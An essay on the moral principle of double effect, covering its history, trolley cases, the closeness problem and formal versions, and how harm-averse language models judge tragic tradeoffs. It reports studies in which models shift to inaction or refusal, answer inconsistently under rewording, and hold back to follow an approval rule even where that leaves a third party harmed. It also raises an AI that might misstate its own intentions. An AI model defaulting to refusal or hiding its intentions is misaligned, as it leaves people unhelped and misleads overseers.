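# Double effect in AI models: how models trained to avoid harm judge choices in which every option harms someone

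## Double effect and choices in which every option harms someone

The moral principle of double effect concerns acts that have both a good result and a bad one. According to its defenders, it can be permissible to cause a grave harm as a foreseen side effect of pursuing a good end, even when causing the same harm as a means to that end would be wrong. Catholic theologians developed the principle over several centuries. Secular philosophers later took it up, and it still figures in arguments about war, medicine and self-defence.

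Many people learn about double effect through two stories about a runaway trolley, which the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson described in *The Trolley Problem* (1985). In the switch case, the trolley is heading for five people who cannot get off the track. A bystander can throw a switch and send it down a side track, where it will kill one person. In the footbridge case, the bystander is standing on a bridge over the track beside a very large man, and the only way to save the five is to push him into the trolley's path. Acting kills one person and saves five in both cases, but Thomson thought the bystander may throw the switch, while everybody she asked about the footbridge said that one may not push.

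Double effect offers an explanation by distinguishing intended harms from foreseen ones. An agent intends a harm if it aims at it, either for its own sake or as a means to something else, and foresees a harm if it expects to cause it but does not aim at it. Thomson's rough test for whether an agent is using someone is to consider what would happen if the one person vanished just before the agent acted. The five would still live in the side-track case, but in the footbridge case there would be nobody to push and the trolley would kill them. Thomson herself found the test too simple and explained the difference by appeal to rights. Strictly speaking, the man's body stops the trolley, not his death. This raises what philosophers call the closeness problem, the difficulty of saying when a harm is so bound up with the means that it counts as intended.

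For a language model trained to avoid harm, "do no harm" works well enough as a rule in most cases. If someone asks for help with a poisoning, the model declines and nobody is worse off. But the rule doesn't settle a tragic tradeoff, a choice where every option, including doing nothing, leads to serious harm. Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, describes the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from a track with five men on it to a track with one. The driver has a duty not to injure the five and a duty not to injure the one, and since he cannot keep both, Foot concludes that he should do the least injury he can. Thomson's bystander is slightly different because he kills nobody by standing still. But five people still die, and a bystander who thinks only about not causing harm accepts that outcome without weighing it.

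In *CORDA*, Singh, Williams and colleagues (2026) tested ten small and mid-sized models on both trolley cases. All ten pulled the lever in more than 90% of runs. When saving the five required pushing someone, nine shifted to inaction in more than half of their runs, even when explicitly told to minimise the number of people harmed. This looks like double effect, but Singh and colleagues lean towards a much cruder explanation. They suggest that the models have learned to avoid outputs that resemble direct harm, and that this avoidance happens to coincide with the principle in familiar cases. Telling these explanations apart requires a clearer statement of what the principle demands.

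### From Aquinas to the four conditions

Discussions of double effect usually start with Thomas Aquinas, who asked in the thirteenth century whether a person may kill an attacker. Augustine had thought this was wrong. Aquinas argued in *Whether it is lawful to kill a man in self-defense?* (CCEL online library) that one act can have two effects, "only one of which is intended". The defender intends to save his own life, not to kill the attacker. Aquinas added that a defender who uses more violence than he needs acts unlawfully, however good his purpose.

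Whether this is already the modern principle depends on what Aquinas meant by "intend". Vicente Alonso argued in 1937 that Aquinas meant only the ultimate end of an action, so a defender may choose the attacker's death as a means, provided he does not want it for its own sake. On that reading, Aquinas permits what the later principle forbids. The Jesuit theologian Joseph Mangan disagrees in *An Historical Analysis of the Principle of Double Effect*, and he has a good argument from the text. Aquinas allows soldiers and officers of the law to intend to kill for the sake of the common good, which is to intend death as a means. So when he denies private defenders the same permission, he must be forbidding them to intend death even as a means. Mangan admits that the matter is not entirely clear, and Kaczor (1998), in *Double-Effect Reasoning*, sides with those who think the reasoning changed in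 character between Aquinas and the later textbooks.

Nobody disputes that the textbooks came to treat it as a general principle. Theologians of the sixteenth century applied the reasoning to one kind of case at a time. In 1647 Domingo de Santa Teresa, one of a group of authors known as the Salmanticenses, gave it a treatment broad enough to cover the whole of moral theology, and Jean-Pierre Gury's textbook of 1850 put it into its modern form. Mangan's own version, published in 1949, has four conditions, and an act must meet all of them at once:

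1. The act in itself is good, or at least morally indifferent.
2. The agent intends the good effect and does not intend the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means by which the good effect comes about.
4. There is a proportionately grave reason for permitting the bad effect.

The fourth condition, proportionality, requires that the good be serious enough to justify the foreseen harm. Modern writers often also require the agent to try to reduce the harm, as someone who truly regretted it would. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* suggests an explicit fifth condition, that the agent minimise the foreseen harm and consider less harmful alternatives. The entry credits Michael Walzer, who argued in 1977 that people who cause harm as a side effect must be willing to take extra risks themselves, or give up some of the benefit, to reduce it. Aquinas's remarks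 on excessive force partly anticipate this idea.

### Two bombers

The standard illustration comes from war. A terror bomber kills civilians to break the enemy's will to fight. A tactical bomber attacks a military target, such as a munitions factory, knowing that the bombs will also kill civilians nearby. Both are equally certain that civilians will die, and the same number die in each case.

Start with the act. Grant that dropping bombs on enemy territory in a just war is indifferent in itself, and both pilots pass. (Describe the terror bomber's act as "killing civilians" and he fails immediately, so a good deal hangs on the description.)

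The terror bomber and the tactical bomber differ in what they intend. The terror bomber intends the deaths, even if he regrets them, because he needs them to break morale. The tactical bomber intends to destroy the factory.

The condition on means, which concerns how the good effect comes about, leads to the same verdict. If every civilian had left town the night before, the tactical bomber's raid would still succeed completely, but the terror bomber's would be pointless. The conditions on intention and means overlap, because Mangan counts means among the things a person intends. But a tactical bomber who privately hopes that many of the townspeople will die fails the condition on intention, even though his plan makes no use of their deaths.

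Proportionality does not distinguish the two pilots, because the numbers are equal, but the tactical bomber's raid can still be disproportionate. If the factory makes buttons for dress uniforms, destroying it could hardly justify a hundred deaths. Even if the factory matters, the pilot has a duty to minimise harm, so he must consider whether he could fly lower, at more danger to himself, or attack when the streets are empty. Double effect therefore supports only the first half of the common summary "terror bombing is wrong, tactical bombing is permissible". The second half depends on facts about the target and the alternatives that the example does not include.

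### Three common misreadings

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on double effect describes three ways people misread the principle. These misreadings matter for experiments on models because either the model or the person who designs the test can make any of them.

Supporters of double effect hold that the difference between aiming at a harm and merely foreseeing it *sometimes* affects what is permissible, but a merely foreseen harm can still be inexcusable. The encyclopedia gives the example of a doctor who treats the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine. The doctor aims only to relieve pain, but that doesn't excuse the death. Foot describes a case, based on a real one, in which merchants sold cooking oil that they knew to be poisonous. She compares them with imaginary gravediggers who hand out the same oil to get more business. Only the gravediggers need anyone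 to die. Foot points out that both groups are murderers, and that a supporter of double effect has no reason to deny it, because earning a living is not the kind of end that could justify those deaths.

People also confuse the principle with the distinction between causing harm and allowing it. These cut across each other, as Foot showed, and all four combinations occur:

| | The agent intends the harm | The agent only foresees the harm |
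| --- | --- | --- |
| **The agent causes it** | Pushing the man off the footbridge | Throwing the switch |
| **The agent allows it** | Letting a beggar starve because researchers need bodies | Withholding a scarce drug from one patient because the same dose will save five others |

The two trolley cases are useful as a pair because both sit in the top row, where whoever acts causes a death. A change in verdict between them therefore cannot come from a general preference for allowing harm over causing it. Looking at one case alone is riskier because some models may have an omission bias, a preference for inaction that persists even when the case is reworded so that inaction leads to the opposite outcome. Such a model will decline to push the man, and on that case its answer will match that of someone who follows Mangan carefully.

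Double effect permits some harms caused as a means, and the remaining misreading is that it permits none. A surgeon who amputates a leg to save a life causes a serious injury as a means, and nobody thinks the surgeon does wrong. The traditional Catholic version absolutely prohibits causing the death of an innocent person for the sake of a good end, but it does not prohibit every harm used as a means. Secular versions are often looser still. Under these versions, a harm may need a better reason to be justified as a means than as a side effect, but a good enough reason could justify it either way. A model that condemns the surgeon is therefore stricter than the principle, and it would be a mistake to count its answer as a success.

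### Harm-averse models and three tests of consistency

A harm-averse model is a language model that its developers have trained, after pretraining, to refuse, avoid or warn against harmful acts. Pretraining teaches a model to predict text but gives it no settled habit of helping or declining. Developers then train it further, which is called fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the developers adjust the assistant so that its answers score well on those predictions. In methods such as Constitutional AI, an AI system does much of the comparing, ranking answers against a written list of principles. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, observe that work on both methods has made refusing dangerous requests a primary training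 objective. Refusing is usually the safe answer to a dangerous request, but in a tragic tradeoff it also leaves someone harmed. Singh and colleagues account for this in their scoring by counting a refusal as a choice of the default outcome, which is what happens if nobody acts and is stated in each prompt.

Whether such a model applies double effect consistently involves several questions, which are easier to follow with a pair of cases. In both, an engineer runs a city's electricity grid, and five hospital patients will die by evening. The engineer can save them only by cutting the power to one street, which will kill a man who lives there on a home ventilator. In the first case, the hospital is short of electricity for the five patients' machines, and cutting off the street frees up enough. In the second, the five need organ transplants, the man is a matching donor, and cutting off the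 street kills him so that surgeons can use his organs. The engineer does the same thing in both cases, and the same number of people live and die. The reason the five are in danger differs, as it more or less has to, but only in the second case does saving them depend on the man's death.

A model shows *sensitivity* if its verdict changes when only the harm's role changes, from side effect to means. For example, a model passes if it permits the power cut for the machines but forbids it for the organs.

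*Invariance* means that the verdict stays the same when only the wording, answer order or framing changes. The same model would not be invariant, despite being sensitive, if it forbade the first power cut when "redirect the supply" was changed to "disconnect the street". A model that forbids both power cuts under every wording is invariant but not sensitive.

*Coherence* means that the model's verdict, its judgement of what the engineer intended and its stated reasons agree with one another. A model's verdicts can fit double effect even when its reasons don't. For example, it might give the expected pair of verdicts but then, when asked, answer that the engineer intended the man's death both times. Or it might permit the first power cut because five lives outweigh one, then forbid the second on the ground that five lives do not outweigh one.

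None of these is a test of whether the model is morally right. A strict consequentialist, for whom only outcomes count, would give the same verdict on both power cuts and could defend it. A failure of sensitivity shows only that a model is not applying double effect to the case.

Invariance has some priority, because the other results are hard to interpret without it. Models' answers are partly random, so a verdict is a rate over many runs, and small changes in presentation can move that rate a lot. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found responses highly sensitive to changes as slight as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)", and concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgements do not stand. Libert and colleagues measured the effect of paraphrase in three simulated workplace dilemmas. They wrote five versions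 of each, kept every morally relevant fact and every number fixed, and ran each version a hundred times at each of five levels of stakes. For eight of the nine models, paraphrase alone moved the rate by more than 50 percentage points in at least one combination of dilemma and stakes, and the largest shift was 99 points. When rewording can change rates this much, a 20-point gap between a means case and a side-effect case, measured with one wording of each, is weak evidence that the model distinguishes between means and side effects.

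Coherence is worth testing because a model can reach an acceptable verdict by almost any route. A group that includes Google DeepMind researchers made a similar argument in *Nature* in 2026. UAB, the university of one of its members, reports that the group wants evidence of how and why a model responds as it does before anyone relies on one for tasks such as allocating organs for transplant. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and Guyot, 2025) scores models on whether they identify the morally relevant features of a case, weigh them, attach reasons to them, reach a judgement that fits, and notice when information is missing. Several models did significantly worse than people at identifying the relevant features when these were mixed with irrelevant details. This matters for double effect because a model that handles trolley cases well, where the causal structure is obvious, may still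 miss the same structure in a longer and messier story.

### Judge, adviser and agent

A model can also have different roles in these choices. It is a *judge* when it assesses someone else's act, for example when a researcher asks whether the engineer did wrong. It is an *adviser* when the engineer asks what to do, and if it refuses to answer, the engineer has to choose alone. It is an *agent* when it controls the grid itself. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar) points out that people increasingly use models as moral advisers and autonomous agents, while evaluations concentrate on whether a model's judgements match human ones.

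Results may differ depending on whether a model is choosing an action or judging someone else's. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) reports experiments that added morally irrelevant material to moral scenarios. Negative material made the models choose less moral actions themselves but disapprove more of other people's behaviour.

*Principled Under Pressure* (2026) contains 264 scenarios in which the model is an agent and a written rule requires approval before it acts. The model can prevent an imminent loss to an absent third party only by breaking the rule, openly and with nothing to gain. It can also log the request and contact the approver, which respects the rule but comes too late to prevent the loss. In the study's main scenarios, following the rule was almost always the less harmful option too, so the results could not show whether the models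 held back to respect the rule or to avoid harm. In the new set the two conflict, and the models' restraint followed the rule rather than the lesser harm.

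## How to tell an intended harm from a foreseen one

An engineer who cuts off a street's power so that surgeons can use one resident's organs to save five patients seems plainly to intend the resident's death. Strictly speaking, though, the surgeons need only his organs. If he could somehow live without them, the five patients would still be saved, and the engineer would presumably be glad. So whether the engineer intends the death or only foresees it depends on how one distinguishes the two, and philosophers have done so in several ways.

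### Three tests on three cases

One approach, called the failure test here, is to ask whether the agent's plan would still succeed without the harm. If it would, the agent doesn't intend the harm, unless he wants it for its own sake. Sharifzadeh (2022), in *The Doctrine of Double Effect and Medical Ethics*, credits a version of this test to Alan Donagan. It resembles Thomson's test, in which the victim vanishes before the agent acts, but the failure test removes only the harm and leaves the victim in place.

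The adjustment test is based on what the agent would do if circumstances changed. *Distinguishing between three versions of The Doctrine of Double Effect hypothesis* (Fitzpatrick, 2014) describes the philosopher Michael Bratman's view that agents intend the consequences they are committed to bringing about. An agent with such a commitment will change the plan if that is needed to bring the consequence about. If two bombers learn that a town will be empty by morning, the terror bomber, who aims to kill civilians, has a reason to fly tonight, while the tactical bomber, who only foresees their deaths, has, if anything, a reason to wait.

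Lawrence Masek proposed a causal-path test in 2010. Under this test, an agent intends an effect if the agent wants it as an end or believes it is part of the causal sequence leading to the end. Any other harm the agent expects is foreseen but not intended, even if it is certain to happen.

By all three tests, the bystander in the switch case does not intend the death of the one person on the side track. If the trolley passed over that person without hurting him, the five would still live. If he began climbing off the track, the bystander would have no reason to stop him. And his death is on a separate causal branch from the one that saves the five.

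The tests give different results in the footbridge case. Masek holds that the harm to the large man is a step on the way to saving the five, so whoever pushes him intends it. On the failure test, the pusher does not intend the harm, because the plan would still have worked if the trolley had stopped against the man and left him unhurt. The adjustment test gives a mixed result. If the man started crawling off the rails, the pusher would have to stop him for the plan to work. But if a padded suit would protect him and still let his body stop the trolley, the pusher could give him one, because the plan requires the collision but doesn't require him to be injured.

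Thomson's loop case makes it harder to tell intended harm from foreseen harm. The side track curves round and rejoins the main track, so a diverted trolley would reach the five from the other side if nothing stopped it. One person is on the loop, and his body is heavy enough to stop the trolley. (If nobody diverts the trolley, the five are together bulky enough to stop it before it reaches him.) The bystander throws the same switch as before, and the same number of people live and die.

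Every test gives the same result for the loop as for the footbridge. The bystander needs the trolley to hit the man but doesn't need him to be hurt, and his injury is part of the rescue in whatever sense the large man's was. So if pushing is wrong because it harms someone as a means, diverting the trolley onto the loop should be wrong too. Thomson thought it was permissible. She granted that some people are less comfortable with it than with the ordinary switch, but she could not believe that an extra bit of track makes a major moral difference. She concluded that no plausible notion of "using" a person would make it wrong for a surgeon to kill a patient for his organs but permissible for the bystander to divert the trolley onto the loop.

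This is a good argument if one shares her verdict on the loop, but people's verdicts are unstable, so it would be rash to use them to refute or defend a principle. Fitzpatrick reviews the experiments. John Mikhail's participants were significantly less likely to permit the ordinary loop than a variant in which a heavy object behind the man would stop the train without him. In 2009, Greene and colleagues found no significant difference and attributed Mikhail's result to his wording, which described the man as a "heavy object" in only one of the two stories. Liao and colleagues told participants that the trolley would go round and kill the five unless it hit the bystander. Participants still generally approved, but more so if they had just read the switch case than if they had just read the footbridge case.

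### The closeness problem

The failure test's result on the footbridge is awkward for double effect, and other cases give the same kind of result. Jonathan Bennett made the same point with the terror bomber, who wants the enemy government to believe that many civilians are dead, but only until it surrenders. *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* (McMahan, 1994) describes a case in which the civilians secretly hide in deep shelters until the war is over. The bomber's plan would still work, so strictly he intends only that they *seem* dead.

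In Foot's example, a party of cave explorers is trapped behind a fat man stuck in the mouth of the cave. Flood water is rising, and they have a stick of dynamite. Foot imagines them arguing that they didn't want to kill him, "only to blow him into small pieces". She rightly thought this was ridiculous, but added that defenders of double effect would have considerable difficulty explaining where to draw the line between intended and foreseen harm.

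McMahan attributes such excuses to a narrow conception of intended means, on which agents intend only what they believe is minimally necessary for their ends. A person's death is hardly ever minimally necessary for anything, so agents could describe almost any killing as a side effect, and double effect would forbid almost nothing. Insisting that whoever intends an end must also intend the means does not help because, as Fitzpatrick points out, the dispute is partly about which effects belong to the means.

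A looser notion of intention creates the opposite problem. The bystander in the switch case knows that diverting the trolley will kill someone almost immediately. If that were enough to count as intending his death, double effect would forbid the act it was supposed to permit. Its defenders need a criterion that counts the death as intended in the footbridge case but not in the switch case, and they need a reason to accept it besides the fact that it gives those answers.

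### Closeness as the answer

Some defenders accept that the pusher may not have the man's death in mind, but argue that certain harms are so close to what a person aims at that the person counts as intending them too. "Close" is hard to define. Elizabeth Anscombe counted a bad effect as intended if it follows immediately and with very high probability. Sharifzadeh, following Warren Quinn, finds this far too broad. When a surgeon removes a pregnant woman's cancerous womb, the fetus dies just as quickly and surely, so Anscombe's test would count the death as intended, even though it is the tradition's standard example of a permissible side effect.

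Other defenders argue that crushing a skull and killing the victim are the same act, since nothing further has to happen for the victim to die, so a person who intends to crush the skull intends to kill. The problem is that turning the trolley onto the side track is also the same act as killing the man who stands there, so this argument would count his death as intended too.

William Fitzpatrick (a different philosopher from the Fitzpatrick cited above) offered a more careful version in 2006. He asks whether the state of affairs the agent intends constitutes the harm or only causes it. Being hit by a trolley hard enough to stop it constitutes being hurt, so an agent who knows this cannot intend the hit and merely foresee the injury. A trolley's being on a side track only causes a man there to be hurt, so an agent can intend the first and merely foresee the second. The test therefore correctly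 classifies the harm as intended in the footbridge case and foreseen in the switch case.

Alison Hills objects that intentions depend on descriptions. A bomber can intend to destroy the ball-bearing factory without intending to destroy the largest factory in the city, even if they are the same building. If someone can intend a thing under one description but not another, a harm can hardly count as intended just because it is closely connected to what the person intends.

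McMahan's objection seems more damaging. Suppose the only defence against a lethal attack is to fire a flame-thrower at the attacker from close range. Followers of Aquinas want to say that the defender intends to incapacitate the attacker and merely foresees killing him. But if killing civilians is too close to making them look dead to count as merely foreseen, then burning a man to death is surely too close to incapacitating him. A closeness rule that counts the terror bomber's killings as intended would therefore count the defender's killing as intended too, and self-defence is the case Aquinas introduced the reasoning to justify. Even Stuchlik (2021), who tries to defend the principle against this objection in *The Closeness Problem*, describes a criterion of closeness as extremely difficult to specify.

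### Keeping intention strict

Joseph Boyle, by contrast, accepts the strict reading and some of its uncomfortable results. His main case is the craniotomy, in which a fetus is stuck in the birth canal and a doctor can save the woman only by crushing its skull. Traditional defenders of double effect condemn this as intended killing. Boyle argues that the doctor intends only to get the fetus through the birth canal, so its death is a side effect, as it is when a surgeon removes a pregnant woman's cancerous womb.

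Don Marquis replied that the same reasoning permits pushing the man off the footbridge, since his death is not part of the plan either. Boyle's defence is that the man goes over the railing against his will. But the fetus hasn't consented to anything, and Marquis points out that one could make the man unconscious first. Sharifzadeh thinks Boyle has a better answer, since he also treats the craniotomy as a kind of self-defence. The fetus, though innocent, is part of what endangers the woman, whereas the man on the bridge endangers nobody. That may well be a real moral difference, but it is explained by who poses the threat and not by what anyone intends.

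Masek's causal-path test is also strict, because it depends on what the agent actually wants and believes, and it does find that the pusher intends the harm. Its weakness is that a causal path can include steps that contribute nothing. In Mikhail's variant of the loop, a heavy object is behind the man. The train hits the man, then hits the object and slows down, and the five escape. The man's death is part of this sequence, so on Masek's test the bystander intends it, even though the rescue would go at least as well if the man were elsewhere. Most of Mikhail's participants thought the act permissible. Masek could count only the steps that help to produce the next one. But that would seem to exclude the man's injury on the footbridge too, because his bulk stops the trolley, not his injury.

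### Direct and indirect agency

In *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, Quinn (1989) stopped trying to show that the terror bomber intends harm. His version of double effect counts against any choice to deliberately affect people in a way that will harm them, whether or not the agent intends the harm. He called this direct agency, in which harm comes to the victims at least partly because the agent deliberately involves them in something to achieve a purpose through their involvement. In indirect agency, either the agent does not intend to involve the victims in this way, or that involvement does not contribute to their harm.

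Whether or not the terror bomber intends the deaths, he certainly intends his bombs to hit these people, which kills them. The pusher certainly intends the man to be in front of the trolley. Both are therefore cases of direct agency, and we don't have to settle whether intending a collision counts as intending the injury. Quinn objected to direct agency on roughly Kantian grounds, because the agent presumes that the victim is "available for one's purposes". He did not think direct agency was always wrong, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he required a larger offsetting benefit for it than for equally harmful indirect agency.

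Quinn's category of direct agency includes some acts that most people admire. Defenders of double effect traditionally excuse a soldier who throws himself on a grenade by arguing that he intends to shield his comrades and only foresees his own death. Shelly Kagan imagines someone else shoving the soldier onto the grenade, and everyone would agree that this person intends the harm as a means. But the soldier's body shields the others in the same way when he jumps, so it is hard to see why the harm should be a means in one case and a side effect in the other. If jumping is direct agency and still permissible, double effect is not what makes it permissible.

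Quinn could answer that a soldier may offer himself, and that nobody else may presume he is available. This answer fits his Kantian rationale, but it does not cover killing in self-defence. Such killing also seems to be direct agency when the defender uses overwhelming force, and the attacker has not consented to it.

Fischer, Ravizza and Copp (1993), in *Quinn on Double Effect*, doubt that Quinn escapes the closeness problem. In their example, Jack wants to ask Mary for a date and would feel awkward with Sam sitting nearby, so he gets Sam to leave by lying about some music at the coffeehouse. On the way there, Sam is killed by a drunk driver. Jack deliberately involved Sam in something to further his own purpose, and Sam died as a result, so on Quinn's account this seems to be harmful direct agency, which can't be right.

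Quinn could tighten the definition to require that the harm come from the exact aspect of the victim's involvement that serves the agent's purpose. Jack wouldn't meet this definition, because he needed Sam out of the library, and being out of the library isn't what killed Sam. But the terror bomber wouldn't meet it either, because he needed the civilians to seem dead, and seeming dead isn't what killed them. Both men meet the looser definition. A definition in between would have to specify how close the useful part of the involvement must be to the harm, which is the question Quinn hoped to avoid.

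McMahan calls Quinn's proposal the most promising in the literature but raises a different objection. To avoid condemning harmless practices such as summoning people for jury duty, Quinn held that direct agency matters only when the act would violate some right anyway. McMahan describes a passer-by who finds an accident victim and is ready to give first aid, despite a small risk of catching a fatal disease from contaminated blood. Then she notices his organ donor card. Two of her friends need transplants, so she calls an ambulance instead, knowing that he will survive just long enough for surgeons to use his organs. If the risk means he has no right to her help, her direct agency doesn't count against her under Quinn's proposal.

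In *Three Cheers for Double Effect* (2014), Nelkin and Rickless keep the distinction between direct and indirect agency but revise it in two ways. They require the agent to foresee the harm, which resolves the case of Jack and Sam. They also argue that people have a right against harmful direct agency that does not depend on any other right, which gives grounds for objecting to the passer-by. In a 2015 survey of proposed solutions, they concluded that the closeness problem is intractable for the traditional principle and that philosophers should stop trying to solve it. In *Will the Real Closeness Problem Please Stand Up?* (2025), Lee compares several versions of the objection, argues that the strongest may be a dilemma that combines two of them, and finds that dilemma still unsolved.

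The answers give different results on cases that look almost alike. In the table, "yes" means the harm falls under the stricter standard, either because the agent intends it or because the act is direct agency. In the last case, one of Fitzpatrick's, the person on the loop is trapped in a car that would stop the trolley even if the car were empty.

| | Strict intention (Boyle) | Causal path (Masek) | Closeness (William Fitzpatrick) | Direct agency (Quinn) |
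| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Switch | No | No | No | No |
| Footbridge | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Loop | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Loop with a heavy object behind the man | No | Yes | No | No |
| Loop with the person in a heavy car | No | Yes | Yes | No |

In 2007, Waldmann and Dieterich ran an experiment resembling the last row, with two people inside a bus on the side track and ten people in danger. Participants approved of diverting the trolley about equally whether or not the track looped back. This fits Quinn's version, because an empty bus would presumably have stopped the trolley just as well. It counts against Masek's and William Fitzpatrick's versions. Boyle's strict reading also fits, but it cannot explain why people object to pushing. On this evidence, Fitzpatrick tentatively prefers Quinn's version as a description of how people judge, though he concedes that some results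 count against it. In one, participants approved of a rescue that works only because a crash throws a passenger against the brake lever and kills him.

Anyone who tests a language model on these cases has to choose among the columns, or at least notice them. If a model answers that the pusher does not intend the man's death, its answer matches Boyle's view and may be coherent. Its answers are inconsistent if it then judges the push wrong on the ground that the pusher intended the death.

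### Double effect in formal logic

Writing the principle as a computer program requires giving every term a definite meaning. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, expressed the principle in a formal logic so that a theorem prover could check whether an action complies. Their system is symbolic AI, which is quite unlike today's language models.

In their notation, Γ is the stock of background statements, and Γ ⊢ φ means that the prover can derive φ from them. A *fluent* is a fact that can change over time, such as *dead(P₃)*, and *Holds(f, t)* means that fluent *f* is true at time *t*. The function μ gives each fluent a numerical value. An agent *a* who performs an action at time *t* complies with double effect, up to some later cut-off time, if four conditions hold:

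- F₁: The action is not forbidden.
- F₂: The total value of the fluents it starts, minus the total value of those it ends, is greater than a threshold γ.
- F₃: The agent intends at least one good effect and no bad one. For every bad effect *f*, Γ ⊬ **I**(*a*, *t*, *Holds(f, y)*), which means that the prover cannot derive that the agent intends *f* to hold at any later time *y*.
- F₄: No bad effect is a means to a good one. They write "*f* is a means to *g*" as *f* ▷ *g*.

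The distinction depends mostly on the symbol ▷, which marks one effect as a means to another. To find out whether *f* is a means to a later effect *g*, the program deletes every statement in Γ that mentions anything named in *f*. If it can then derive that *g* does not happen, *f* was a means to *g*.

In their version of the footbridge case, a trolley is heading along a track towards P₁ at position 4 and P₂ at position 5, and the agent can push P₃ onto position 3. The push is not forbidden in itself, so it meets F₁. Each death has a value of −1 and the threshold is 0.5, so exchanging two deaths for one meets F₂. For F₃, the program starts from an obligation to keep P₁ and P₂ alive and derives an intention that they not die. It cannot derive an intention that P₃ die, so the push meets F₃ as well. To test F₄, the program takes the bad effect, *dead(P₃)*, and deletes every statement that mentions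 P₃. With nothing at position 3, the trolley rolls on and P₁ and P₂ die. P₃'s death was therefore a means, so the push fails F₄.

In the switch case, P₃ stands on the other track. If the program deletes him, the trolley still turns away and P₁ and P₂ still live, so the action meets all four conditions.

The closeness problem therefore remains in the formal version. As Bennett would expect, the pusher does not intend the death, and only F₄ rules out his act. F₄ does this by deleting the *person*, much as Thomson's vanishing test does, so it would presumably also forbid diverting the trolley in the loop case. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord mention Frances Kamm's "doctrine of triple effect", which allows some acts of that sort as long as the agent does not explicitly intend the harm. They also admit that their definition of means is "far from perfect". For example, if the first event is a bat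 hitting a window, deleting everything in it removes the window as well as the bat, which leaves no window to break.

The program also needs information about what the agent intends. In one example, two self-driving systems each hit a dog to avoid hitting a person. One of them has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so when it can. Both behave identically, but only the system without that intention complies with double effect. An outsider who sees only inputs and outputs could not tell them apart. One could ask each system to state its intentions, but that would mean relying on its honesty.

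### Inferring intention from choices

*Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making* (Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2015) presents a model that infers a person's intentions from their actions. It represents a choice as an influence diagram, a causal network with three kinds of node: decisions, states of the world, and utilities, which record how much the agent values each result. The agent picks the policy with the highest expected utility. To find the intended outcomes, the model removes nodes from the diagram and recalculates the best policy. The intention is a smallest set of foreseen outcomes whose removal would change that policy.

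In the switch case, the agent would still throw the switch if the nodes for the man on the side track were removed, so hitting and killing him are both side effects. If the five people on the main track were removed, the agent would have no reason to act, because throwing a switch has a small downside, so saving them is intended. In the loop case, removing the node for the man's *death* doesn't change the agent's policy, but removing the node for the trolley *hitting* him does, because the trolley would then go on to the five. The agent therefore intends to hit him but not to kill him. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues suggest that this intention to harm explains why Mikhail's participants found the loop less permissible. Their explanation requires that hitting a man with a trolley count as harming him, whether or not the agent cares what the blow does to him, which is very close to Quinn's position.

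The model also covers plans with several steps. Suppose someone throws a switch to divert a trolley from one person towards five, intending to throw a second switch a moment later to send it down an empty track. On its own, the first step looks seriously wrong. The model treats both steps as parts of one intended plan, in which nobody dies.

An observer usually has to guess what the agent wants, so the model starts with a low prior probability that people want to kill and updates it by Bayes' rule after seeing the choice. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested this part of the model on 100 online participants. They varied who stood on each track, using one, two or five strangers or the agent's brother, and asked whether throwing the switch was permissible and whether the agent threw it *in order to* kill. Participants were most likely to infer an intention to kill when throwing the switch saved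 no lives overall or sent the trolley towards the brother. The model's predictions correlated with the average answers at 0.97. To predict permissibility, it gave a weight of 0.8 to inferred intention and 0.2 to the numbers of lives. All eleven set-ups used an ordinary side track, so the close fit is evidence about how people infer motives from numbers and relationships. The experiment did not test the claim about the loop, which rests on Mikhail's disputed result.

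## Whether intention affects what is permissible

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues could predict people's verdicts largely from the intentions that people inferred. Philosophers have become more doubtful that people are right to judge this way. McMahan (2009) writes in *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War* that until around 1970 most moral philosophers thought an agent's intention could affect whether an act was permissible, but that double effect has probably become a minority position since then. McMahan, who still thinks intention matters, recalls that when he was an editor of the journal *Ethics*, junior philosophers sent in papers that dismissed the principle in a footnote.

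### The argument from using people

Quinn objected to presuming that other people are available for one's purposes. His objection suggests an argument with three premises:

1. Using people for one's own purposes wrongs them in a way that harming them incidentally does not.
2. Harming people as a means to an end is using them for one's own purposes.
3. An act that wrongs someone in an extra way needs a stronger justification.

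It follows that harming people as a means needs a stronger justification than causing them the same harm as a side effect.

The claim that using people wrongs them is too broad. A shopkeeper who is kind to customers because kindness brings them back is using them, but does them no wrong. Reibetanz (1998), in *A Problem for the Doctrine of Double Effect*, points out that a simple appeal to "using" implies that it is wrong even to benefit people as a means. Quinn's version is narrower. He objects to the attitude of an agent who harms people as a means, which is that the victims are there for the agent's purposes.

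Thomson (1991), in *Self-Defense*, doubts that even harming people by using them is generally worse than harming them in other ways. In her example, you are working on a subway track and a train is coming. If another workman is standing in the only alcove, you could pull him out into the train's path and take his place, or force your way in and crush him to death. If there is no alcove, you could shove him in front of the train to stop it. Only the shove uses him, but Thomson sees no difference in how bad the three acts are. She thinks crushing a man to get into an alcove shows him no more respect than using him, because it treats him as if he weren't there.

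A defender of double effect can reply that saving one life doesn't justify killing a bystander in any of these ways, so the comparison doesn't show what would be permissible if the act saved five. Thomson's remark about respect is harder to answer, because Quinn's rationale is also about a kind of disrespect.

Harming someone as a means does not always involve using them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a parent who throws a child out of a burning building to save its life. The parent deliberately exposes the child to a grave risk, and if the child dies, the act fits Quinn's definition of harmful direct agency. But nobody would accuse the parent of using the child. The premise that harming someone as a means involves using them is plausible only when one person is harmed to benefit others, as in the footbridge case.

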